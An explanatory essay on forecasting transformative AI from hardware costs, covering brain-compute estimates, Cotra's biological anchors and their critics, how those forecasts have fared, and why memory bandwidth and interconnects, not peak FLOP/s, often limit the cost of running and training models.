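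These costs shouldn't be added together, because a machine bought for its communication also provides arithmetic. The price depends on the more demanding requirement. If the brain needs only 10¹³·⁵ FLOP/s, a forecaster who counts arithmetic would conclude that hardware became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker years before 2015, while one who counts communication would conclude that it was still at least 47 times too expensive in 2015.

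The choice of metric also changes the date range. If prices fall tenfold every four years, as AI Impacts assumed, the price of matching the brain's arithmetic (FLOP/s) reaches $100 an hour between 2008 and 2054, and the price of matching its communication (TEPS) does so between 2022 and 2028. The communication range is narrower because it comes from a single method with two uncertain inputs, while the arithmetic range pools rival theories of how the brain works, so the narrower range doesn't reflect better knowledge. AI Impacts had no separate price history for TEPS, so it used the rate of decline for FLOP/s, citing evidence that the two measures rise together across computers. If prices fall tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, the pace AI Impacts later found for graphics chips, the communication dates move to between 2032 and 2067.

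### Does hardware already cost less than people?

Whether machines can compete with people depends on wages as well as on the brain's computing power. Grace (2015) estimated that a computer matching Moravec's figure for the brain cost about $3 an hour in 2015, and that such a computer had been cheaper than a person paid $100 an hour since about 2009. She noted that if Moravec was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. Using Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ instead, the computer would have cost $1,000 an hour in 2015, and Grace expected that to fall to $100 about four years later.

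The threshold of 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar that AI Impacts published in 2017 comes from a more explicit version of this test. The group converted its TEPS estimate into FLOP/s, using the ratio between the two in a handful of supercomputers, and got 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ for the brain. Dividing the brain's speed by $2.6 million, the break-even price at $100 an hour, gives

10¹⁶ / (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 0.4 × 10¹⁰ and 34 × 10¹⁶ / (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

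Epoch AI estimated that the average AI chip purchase at the end of 2025 provided 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. Dividing by 16 bits gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, near the top of the band. The average was already within the band in early 2023, at 3.5 × 10¹⁰, and another year of growth at 49 per cent would push it above the band. Google's TPU v6e is already above it, at about 22 × 10¹⁰ based on Google's own procurement cost. At the late-2025 average, a brain-equivalent machine costs between $4 and $150 an hour over three years.

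This result holds under some obvious corrections. If real workloads achieve a third of peak speed, the average falls to about 3 × 10¹⁰, still inside the band. If the worker costs $20 an hour, the band rises fivefold to between 2 × 10¹⁰ and 65 × 10¹⁰, and the average stays inside. Servers, electricity and idle time would make the machine more expensive. The conversion from TEPS is less certain than any of these, because AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as supercomputers.

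The test also doesn't show whether anyone has a program worth running on the machine. Carlsmith noted that the hardware needed to run a system is a small part of what it takes to create one, since training means running it many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games of Go during training. AI Impacts, which thought in 2017 that human-level hardware might already exist, took the absence of human-level AI as some evidence that hardware doesn't matter so much.

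### Cotra's biological anchors

In her 2020 model, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI with that year's algorithms, and how soon that much would become affordable.

For the first part, she estimated how much computation had gone into "training" the human brain. The question has no single natural reading, so she used six, which she called biological anchors, and spread her confidence across them. Epoch AI summarises them as follows:

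| Anchor | What it counts | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized neural network, with quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The brain-sized network, with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
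| Long horizon | The brain-sized network, with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs by age 32. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra's median for this anchor is ten thousand times higher, largely because she expected human engineers to do worse than nature. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm.

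The three horizon anchors depend on how much experience a system needs before it can tell whether a small change to it was an improvement. Cotra measured this horizon in subjective seconds, the time a person would take to process the same data. A person reads three or four words in one second. Her short horizons run from one subjective second to a thousand, the medium ones to a million and the long ones to a billion. If a system can learn from a months-long project only after finishing it, it needs months of computation each time it learns something. Cotra called the horizon length the model's largest source of uncertainty.

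Three trends determine when a project can afford the training. Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after six orders of magnitude. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks the first twenty years' gain, about 144-fold, into parts: threefold from better transistors, sixfold from designing chips for deep learning, and three doublings from cheaper production as designs stabilize. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three and a half years, also up to a limit.

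In a 2022 revision, Cotra expected a dollar to buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷. The medium-horizon anchor is about 8 million times larger. In a simplified calculation where computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, spending every 2 and algorithmic efficiency every 3, the combined growth rate is 0.28 + 0.35 + 0.23 = 0.86 a year. The gap closes in ln(8 × 10⁶) / 0.86, or a little under 19 years, around 2043. Her full model gives a later date because it limits each trend and puts weight on larger anchors. It gave an 8 per cent chance that the training would be affordable by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

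### Is the brain any guide at all?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that choosing better anchors can't fix this approach, because how much computing AI needs depends on how much its builders understand about intelligence, and nobody knows how one varies with the other. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, so the brain's operation count is no better a basis for a forecast than its power consumption.

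In 1988 Moravec forecast that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second by 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not come with them. Yudkowsky imagines Moravec pointing out that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only seven years. Because computing power grows exponentially, a badly measured requirement shifts the forecast date only a little, but the date could be off by any amount if the quantity measured was never the requirement.

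But the energy comparison goes too far, because giving a computer more watts doesn't make it more capable, while training AI systems with more computation has improved them quite predictably. Epoch AI explains that these regular improvements were among Cotra's reasons for building the model around computing. They show that the amount of computation matters, but they can't show that AI becomes transformative when it reaches the brain's total.

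Yudkowsky also thought that the errors run mostly in one direction, because good engineers should need less computation than the brain uses. By his estimate, the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. Neurons are also slow, typically firing at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to work in parallel on problems that a fast chip could solve step by step. Cotra instead assumed that present-day engineers' AI methods are roughly two and a half orders of magnitude worse than the brain.

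Cotra's defenders reply that the model sets a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. Training one enormous network is a brute-force route, and if a cheaper route exists, somebody may well find it first. For this reason, Cotra expected the model to underestimate the probability of transformative AI by distant dates. She also expected it to overestimate the probability for near dates, because regulation and other bottlenecks could cause delays. Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the brute-force route works at all, and he doubted that scaling up the language models of the time would produce anything far beyond them.

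Yudkowsky has been wrong about that so far. In his February retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) judged that the link between computation and capability had mostly held, and that no new paradigm had replaced the one Cotra assumed. He counted one notable break, around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation on each answer, but he thought it too small to explain why Cotra's forecast was so late. He also credited Yudkowsky with expecting AI well before 2050, either because deep learning would pay off early or because researchers would find something better.

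Yudkowsky also argued that forecasters always place AI about thirty years ahead, an observation he attributes to the writer Charles Platt. Cotra's 2050 fits this pattern exactly. This is weak evidence against her inputs, and her later forecasts did not fit the pattern. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 35 per cent chance by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her median had moved to about 2040, eighteen years ahead.

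### How the forecasts have fared

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides a second set of forecasts to test. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. One question asked for the lowest price at which a widely used processor would deliver a billion FLOP/s by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) turned the forecasts for this and two other questions into inputs for Cotra's model.

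| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | Roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ in late 2025 |
| Doubling time of computing per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Above $35 million by 2023 |
| Doubling time of spending on it | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 0.8 years since 2016 |
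| Halving time of the requirement through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 0.6 years |
| Median date for affordable training | 2050 | About 2090 | |

The figure of 4 × 10¹⁸ is a rough estimate that depends on assuming the average AI chip of late 2025 runs for three years at half its peak speed. It excludes servers and electricity. Using an estimate that Epoch made in 2023, Hadshar judged that Cotra's and the superforecasters' price forecasts were both already inaccurate by then, and that Cotra's would end up closer. Part of the gap between the forecasts arose because the superforecasters had to predict retail prices at launch, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, which she put at two- to threefold. Some forecasters also worked from old data and predicted future prices above those already available.

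The doubling times are harder to score. The tournament's figures for price and spending are averages up to 2050, and Cotra's run to 2100, so a few fast years can't refute either. But both sets of forecasters started from a slower pace than the one that followed. The cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, according to Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024). Even so, Cotra's figure of $1 billion by 2025 was probably too high. The most expensive run known in 2023 had cost between $35 million and $100 million. Two more years of 2.4-fold growth would bring that to between $200 million and $580 million.

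The difference between 2050 and 2090 comes mainly from the growth rates for price and spending, especially spending. The superforecasters' inputs gave a 35 per cent chance that the training would be affordable by 2070, but when asked directly, they put the chance of transformative AI by that year at under 4 per cent. For that question, they had to imagine a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent.

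Alexander concluded that Cotra was fairly close on price and spending but far off on algorithms. She had expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but the rate was closer to 200 per cent. Her main source, a study of image recognition, had found that the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that because she thought researchers could improve a narrow task with a clear benchmark faster than a broad one. Later research found faster progress on harder tasks, which had more room for improvement. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

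In the simplified calculation, raising algorithmic progress alone to 200 per cent a year brings the crossing forward by nine years, from 2043 to 2034. Raising only growth in computing per dollar, from Cotra's 32 per cent a year to 49 per cent, brings it forward by about two years, to 2041. Tom Davidson published a later version of the model in 2023, with a median forecast of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's measured rates into that version in 2025, the forecast moved to 2030.

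The forecasting critic Nostalgebraist had complained that Cotra's elaborate model amounted largely to an assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned almost in passing that the algorithm forecast had little support. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that she had entered the key growth rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates that later fell in the middle of the range under debate.

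Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by five orders of magnitude. Closing that gap would take 29 years at 49 per cent growth a year, and about 13 at the combined pace in the simplified calculation. Epoch's data, as Alexander reports them, show effective compute (physical computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) growing 10.7-fold a year, which would close the gap in under five years.

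Nobody has yet confirmed any of the anchors. Alexander thinks the shortest horizons have been ruled out, because AI systems already handle tasks that take people hours without being transformative. But the horizon in Cotra's model concerns feedback during training, not the length of the tasks a system can do. A system trained with quick feedback may still manage long tasks, and in 2022 Cotra gave the potential of short-horizon training as one reason for moving her forecast earlier.

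MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* puts the training compute of today's frontier models at around 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year for six years, matching those models with 2020 methods would take about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is above the lifetime anchor and about three orders of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would close that gap in three years.

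That conversion depends on the anchors describing the algorithms of 2020, and they may not. In a comment reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that Cotra based her estimate that AI methods were two and a half orders of magnitude worse than the brain on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a graphics chip with the brain's. Most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If so, the year from which the model starts counting algorithmic progress is arbitrary. Moving it by twenty years changes the computing requirement about a hundredfold if algorithmic progress halves it every three years, and more than a billionfold if algorithms improve threefold every year.

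## Why is the price of arithmetic not the price of running AI?

The comparisons with the brain mostly priced hardware by its peak arithmetic speed. A chip that runs a language model often runs far below that speed, because it has to fetch numbers from memory before calculating with them, and fetching can take hundreds of times longer than calculating. The price of arithmetic can therefore fall without making the AI cheaper to run.

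### The roofline model

Engineers estimate how fast a chip can run a given workload with the roofline model, which Samuel Williams and colleagues published in 2009. Its formula is

attainable speed = min( peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte ).

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic the workload does on each byte it fetches from memory. The workload's attainable speed rises with this quantity until it reaches the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Below that peak, memory bandwidth limits the speed, so faster arithmetic makes no difference.

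Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second and reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory. A workload therefore has to do about 590 operations per byte it reads to use the chip fully.

Suppose the H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads every parameter and uses it in one multiplication and one addition. At 8 bits a parameter takes up one byte, so the workload does only two operations per byte. The times for one token are

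- reading: (70 × 10⁹ bytes) / (3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 21 milliseconds
- arithmetic: (2 × 70 × 10⁹ operations) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 0.07 milliseconds.

A single user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second. Ten times the H100's arithmetic speed would not raise that limit, but more memory bandwidth would. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100 but reads 4.8 terabytes a second, which cuts the minimum time per token from 21 milliseconds to about 15.

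Reading a prompt wastes much less of the chip's arithmetic capacity than writing an answer. The model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so each parameter the chip fetches is used for thousands of tokens. An 8,000-token prompt takes about 0.6 seconds of arithmetic, while reading the parameters once still takes 21 milliseconds. A 1,000-token answer then takes 21 seconds, nearly all of it spent moving data, because the chip reads the parameters again for each token.

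### Sharing the reading among users

Companies with many users reduce this waste by batching, or processing several requests together. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every request in the batch. The table shows the effect for the 70-billion-parameter model on one H100, ignoring the text of the conversations.

| Users at once | Reading, ms | Arithmetic, ms | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
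|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.07 | 48 | 48 |
| 30 | 21 | 2.1 | 1,440 | 48 |
| 300 | 21 | 21 | 14,100 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 71 | 14,100 | 14 |

Serving 300 users at once instead of one makes each token almost 300 times cheaper on the same chip and hardly slows anyone down. Beyond that point, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the model's weights from memory, so adding users slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

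When a chip serves many users at once, reading their conversations from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. The system stores a record of each earlier token, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new one. Meta's Llama 3 70B stores 163,840 numbers per token, so at 8 bits each, an 8,000-token conversation takes up 1.3 gigabytes, all of which the chip has to read for each token it writes. To write one token for each of 300 such users, it would have to read about 390 gigabytes of conversation and 70 gigabytes of parameters. That would take 138 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take about 24.

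Serving more users at once can't remove the memory bottleneck, because the chip must read each user's conversation separately. Once a conversation passes roughly 1,500 tokens, reading it takes longer than all the arithmetic for that user's next token. Beyond that length, memory speed limits how fast the chip generates tokens, however many users share it.

The H100 couldn't hold 300 of these conversations, because its 80 gigabytes of memory only have room for the parameters and seven conversations. If many chips share one copy of the parameters, each can hold at most 61 conversations, which would keep its arithmetic units busy about a fifth of the time. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, treat memory capacity as a third limit that the roofline model leaves out. A chip that has no memory left for more requests can fall short of both its peak arithmetic speed and its peak bandwidth.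 Buying more chips adds memory, but it also adds arithmetic units that will stand idle.

They expect AI agents to make this worse. An agent working on code often calls its software tools 20 or 30 times per task, and everything it reads and writes stays in its context, which can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a million. At 300,000 tokens, Llama 3 70B's record of the context takes up 49 gigabytes at 8 bits, more than half of an H100's memory for a single user.

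Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies the roofline idea to a whole system. It models Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The total time for a batch is the longer of its arithmetic time and its data-movement time. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, a batch of B users needs about 1.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of data movement. The two are equal at about 870 users. With 25,000-token prompts, they are equal at only 130 users. Arithmetic therefore becomes the limit with fewer users when prompts are longer, which seems at first to contradict Zhao and Liu on long conversations.

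This is because Kimi compresses its stored context heavily, so there is less to read, and because Epoch assumes that the system processes each prompt from scratch. Some of that arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length, since the model compares every token with all the earlier ones. An agent's prompt, however, is mostly conversation that the system has already processed and stored. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, reports that agents' requests reuse stored context at very high rates, and that this context takes up so much chip memory that operators have to move some of it to slower memory. Reuse removes most of the prompt arithmetic, but the system still has to read the stored context. Zhao and Liu's account therefore probably fits coding agents better, and Epoch itself describes software-engineering requests as more deeply memory-bound.

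The cost of a token depends on how fast the service delivers tokens to each user. In November 2026 the benchmarking group MLCommons published results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the system produced 48,929 tokens a second when handling 1,536 requests at once (32 per user) and 804 when handling five (161 per user). If both runs used the same amount of hardware, a token cost about sixty times as much in the faster service. Hardware that improves by 49 per cent a year would need about ten years to make up a sixtyfold difference.

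### Training

Training does far more arithmetic per byte fetched from memory than generating text does, because it processes a lot of text in parallel, as a model does when it reads a prompt. Memory bandwidth therefore limits training less.

Training a large model takes thousands of chips. Google used 6,144 to train its language model PaLM, for example. The chips have to repeatedly combine the corrections each has calculated for the model's parameters, then share the updated parameters. Zhao and Liu consider the links between chips a more important bottleneck in training a model than in running it, where memory is usually the first limit.

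The links between chips are slower than a chip's own memory. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), Nvidia's own links let an H100 exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, a little over a quarter of its memory bandwidth. PCI Express, the general-purpose connection in ordinary computers, carries a seventh of that, and its speed had only quadrupled since 2011. For this reason, a gaming card can offer more FLOP/s per dollar than a data-centre chip and still be a poor choice for training a large model.

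Jung (2025) goes further in *Compute Can't Handle the Truth*, arguing that communication between chips often takes up most of the running time at large scale. Jung works for Panmnesia, which develops interconnect technology and so has an interest in that conclusion. Developers can keep that share lower, though. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43 per cent of peak speed while training Llama 3.1 405B on as many as 16,000 H100s. If a chip reaches about 65 per cent of its peak when it is only calculating, Meta's chips were calculating for around three-fifths of the run.

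### How much of the peak do real workloads reach?

Meta's figures are typical of well-run training. The cloud company CoreWeave reports more than 50 per cent on Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and says most public results fall between 35 and 45 per cent. Epoch's 2023 study gives a wider range for AI training, 20 to 70 per cent, and only 5 to 20 per cent for common supercomputing jobs.

No single figure describes utilisation when running a model. The one-user example above uses about 0.3 per cent of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, while a large batch of short requests could use most of it. Measuring each limit separately is more informative. Epoch fitted its 2026 model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version of the same language model. It found that systems reached 65 per cent of peak speed when arithmetic was the limit, and 30 per cent of peak bandwidth when data movement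 was. Each token also took a fixed extra 5 milliseconds. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes time spent passing data between chips, which Epoch's model doesn't represent separately.

These losses cut Epoch's estimate of what a GB200 rack can produce by more than a third, to 400,000 tokens a second. They also make memory even more of a bottleneck, because real systems lose a larger share of their memory bandwidth than of their arithmetic capacity. If the same percentages applied to the 70-billion-parameter example, arithmetic would become the limit at about 640 users instead of 300.

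### Arithmetic pulled ahead of memory, until recently

The imbalance between arithmetic and memory built up over many years. In a 2023 study of 47 chips that researchers had used for machine learning since 2010, Epoch found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and memory bandwidth each took about four years to double. At those rates, a decade multiplies arithmetic speed by 20 and bandwidth by less than 6. The memory estimates are less certain, with ranges of three to six years for capacity and three to five for bandwidth, but even doubling every three years is slower than the rate for arithmetic. Rahman (2024) found the same pace for 16-bit arithmetic in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*.

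Shorter number formats further widened the gap between arithmetic and memory. The 2.3-year doubling time compares chips at a fixed precision, but developers were also switching to shorter numbers. Going from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to the specialised 16-bit kind made the average chip in Epoch's study about eight times as fast at arithmetic. The same memory bandwidth could carry only twice as many of the shorter numbers, so the gap grew by another factor of four.

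In more recent data, memory bandwidth is catching up with arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts the growth of total arithmetic speed at 3.4-fold. Most of this growth comes from selling more chips, which raises both totals alike, so the gap between the two rates implies that bandwidth per unit of arithmetic rose by about 20 per cent a year.

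The bandwidth estimate is fairly robust. When Epoch AI varied its assumptions about which versions of each chip were sold, growth stayed between 4.0- and 4.5-fold a year. The hardest part was estimating how many buyers had moved from the H100 to the H200, because Nvidia reports the two together. That move probably explains some of bandwidth's catching up with arithmetic, since the H200 has more bandwidth than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed.

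The latest estimate shows a larger difference. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips.

But individual chips don't all follow the aggregate trend. The next table shows how many users have to share a chip before arithmetic becomes the limit, calculated from published specifications. It uses the shortest number format each chip supports and, like the earlier table, leaves out stored context.

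| Chip | Format | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Bandwidth, terabytes per second | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8-bit | 1,980 | 3.35 | 296 |
| GB200 | 4-bit | 10,000 | 8 | 313 |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 15,000 | 8 | 469 |

The GB200 kept roughly the same ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth as the H100. The GB300 then added 50 per cent more 4-bit arithmetic and about 54 per cent more memory capacity, but no more bandwidth. A forecaster who counts 4-bit operations would call it 50 per cent faster, although it would generate text for a single user no faster than the GB200. Some other designs avoid this bandwidth limit by keeping a model's parameters on the processor itself.

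Memory latency, the delay before data begin to arrive, also matters. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation of GPUs, but latency has not improved at all. Latency makes little difference at ordinary speeds, but it becomes important for services that try to generate each token in under a millisecond.

Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52 per cent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. The logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, stayed near 13 per cent. FLOP/s per dollar therefore measures the speed of a part that accounts for only about an eighth of component costs.

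### Heim's objections to peak FLOP/s

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing, listed the weaknesses of FLOP/s per dollar in an appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute*. His main objection is that data sheets give a chip's speed on a perfectly balanced workload, and hardly any real workload is perfectly balanced. The first reason he gives is that chips have to communicate. Ten chips rated at 10 trillion FLOP/s each don't deliver 100 trillion together, because they spend time exchanging data and some of the work doesn't divide neatly among them. Software matters too, since a program has to translate the model into instructions that suit the particular chip, and finding the best translation can be extremely hard.

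He also objected to counting FLOP without naming the number format. When Nvidia replaced its V100 with the A100, it roughly doubled the speed of the specialised AI circuits, the memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips, but barely changed ordinary 32-bit speed. A 32-bit metric would have missed most of that improvement. The choice of format can also change which chip looks best. In Epoch's 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX offered the most 32-bit arithmetic per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the Radeon. The word "operation" is ambiguous too, because some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count two.

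Heim worried less about **operating costs**. He estimated that an A100 system drawing 6.5 kilowatts would use about $6,800 of electricity a year, or 2 to 3 per cent of its purchase price of $200,000 to $300,000. He suspected that cooling, administration and engineering would add more, but had no figures for them. Electricity costs are also likely to grow relative to hardware costs. In Epoch's 2023 study, arithmetic per dollar of hardware doubled every 2.1 years, while arithmetic per watt doubled only every three. If electricity prices stay constant, those rates double the cost of electricity relative to hardware about every seven years.

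Heim concluded that the industry had a "processing overhang", meaning that chips could already calculate faster than memory and links could supply them with data. Better memory would then let people use computing power they had already paid for, and usable computing could jump without any change in FLOP/s per dollar. The growth of agent capacity in 2026 looks like a modest case of this, although the added memory came with new chips, so it didn't make much more of the old chips' computing power usable.

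He proposed adjusting peak speeds for utilisation, watching memory bandwidth more closely, and developing metrics from benchmarks that time real AI workloads, such as those of MLCommons. Those timings include the effects of communication, software and memory, but when he wrote, they went back only to 2017.

### The case for keeping FLOP/s

For training, the objections change the level of the price more than its trend. If developers reach 40 per cent of peak speed, useful arithmetic costs two and a half times what the data sheet implies, but its price falls at the same rate as the data-sheet price as long as they keep reaching 40 per cent. Even a rise from 20 to 70 per cent, the full width of Epoch's training range, would be a one-off gain worth about three years of hardware progress at 49 per cent a year. Ignoring that gain would be a small error next to the uncertainty about how much training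 transformative AI needs. Cotra's anchors are also totals of training arithmetic, so the price of arithmetic is the natural one to compare them with.

Epoch's 2023 study justifies using peak speed as an upper limit and a common basis for comparing chips. Utilisation depends on the model, the software and the engineers' skill, so a forecaster who tried to include it for every chip since 2006 would have to guess most of the values.

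Running AI is the harder case, but engineers have found many ways to use arithmetic that would otherwise go to waste. Besides batching, a system can process one user's prompt while it writes another's answer, since the first task mainly needs arithmetic and the second mainly needs bandwidth. It can also have a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them all at once, which yields several tokens per pass through the parameters. Epoch puts the gain from this guessing and checking at about threefold for writing and 1.6- to twofold overall. Kimi's compressed context similarly uses about four times as much arithmetic for each comparison between tokens but reads far less data. These methods substitute cheap arithmetic for expensive bandwidth, so the price of arithmetic still matters to people who are short of memory.

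In Epoch's May 2026 model, the number of tokens that the world's chips could produce with a fixed AI model grew about 3.4-fold a year, for both short and long prompts. Total arithmetic grew at the same rate, which suggested that FLOP/s was a good guide to growth in running capacity. Li estimated in November that capacity for agents grew almost 1.8 times as much as arithmetic within a single year, which weakens that argument. The same spending paid for both, so a forecaster who tracked only FLOP/s per dollar would have underestimated the improvement by that factor.

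Before 2023 the error probably ran the other way. Epoch's figures for that period imply that arithmetic per dollar grew by about 39 per cent a year and bandwidth per dollar by about 22 per cent. At those rates, a thousandfold shortfall in hardware performance per dollar would take 21 years to close if arithmetic is the limit, and 34 years if bandwidth is. Because the error has changed direction, a forecaster can't correct for it with a fixed percentage.

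## In what ratio should arithmetic, memory and bandwidth be combined?

A forecaster who doesn't know whether arithmetic or memory will be the limit can price both together. The simplest way is to draw up a bundle, a fixed list of hardware quantities, and follow what the whole list costs:

C(t) = p_A(t)·q_A + p_M(t)·q_M + p_B(t)·q_B.

A, M and B stand for arithmetic, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Each q is a fixed quantity of one component, and each p is that component's unit price in year t. The component ratio is the proportions between the quantities, and choosing a different ratio can move the forecast by a decade.

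### How the ratio moves the date

Suppose the price of arithmetic halves every two years and the price of memory every four, and leave bandwidth out for now. If arithmetic makes up a share s of the bundle's initial cost, then after t years

C(t)/C(0) = s · 2^(−t/2) + (1 − s) · 2^(−t/4).

| Arithmetic's share of initial cost | Years until the bundle is 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13.3 |
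| 90% | 15.9 |
| 50% | 22.7 |
| 10% | 26.0 |
| 0% | 26.6 |

Suppose a bundle costs $100, with $90 for arithmetic and $10 for memory. After 16 years the arithmetic costs 35 cents and the memory 63 cents, so memory's share of the total has risen from a tenth to nearly two-thirds. The bundle's rate of decline at any moment is the average of the two components' rates, weighted by what each costs at that moment, so it starts close to arithmetic's rate and moves towards memory's.

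This drift makes it risky to extrapolate a bundle's trend from a few years of data. At its initial pace, the $100 bundle would become a hundred times cheaper in 14 years, which is only two years too early. For a millionfold fall, the same extrapolation gives 42 years instead of the correct 66.

The ratio has a limited effect, however. Once the slow component dominates the cost, every bundle's cost falls at the same pace, and the 90 per cent bundle stays at most 12.7 years ahead of the 10 per cent one. The slow component need not be memory. In Epoch AI's data since 2022, total bandwidth has grown faster than total arithmetic for the same spending. If that continued, arithmetic would eventually dominate the bundle's cost.

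### Four ways to combine the prices

Statisticians who compile consumer price indices face the same problem, and their formulas differ in what they assume about substitution.

A fixed basket, or Laspeyres index, prices the starting quantities at every date. It assumes buyers need the same amount of memory however cheap arithmetic becomes. An updated basket, or Paasche index, prices the quantities people buy at the later date. A geometric mean multiplies together the price ratios (later price over starting price), each raised to the power of its share of spending. It assumes people keep those shares constant, buying more of whatever gets cheaper.

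After eight years at the rates above, arithmetic is 16 times cheaper and memory 4 times cheaper. If buyers split their spending evenly at the start, the three methods give:

| Method | Calculation | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed basket | 1 / (0.5/16 + 0.5/4) | 6.4 |
| Geometric mean | 16^0.5 × 4^0.5 | 8 |
| Updated basket, spending still split evenly | 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 | 10 |

The result from the updated basket depends on how buyers changed their purchases. If they had kept buying the original quantities, memory would take 80 per cent of their spending by the eighth year, and the updated basket would also give 6.4. If they split their spending evenly, updating the quantities every year instead of once lowers the result to about 8.2, close to the geometric mean.

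For the three sets of starting costs, the geometric mean falls a hundredfold in 14, 18 and 24 years, and the fixed basket does so in 16, 23 and 26 years. The two differ most when the starting costs are balanced, because buyers then have the most to gain from switching between arithmetic, memory and bandwidth.

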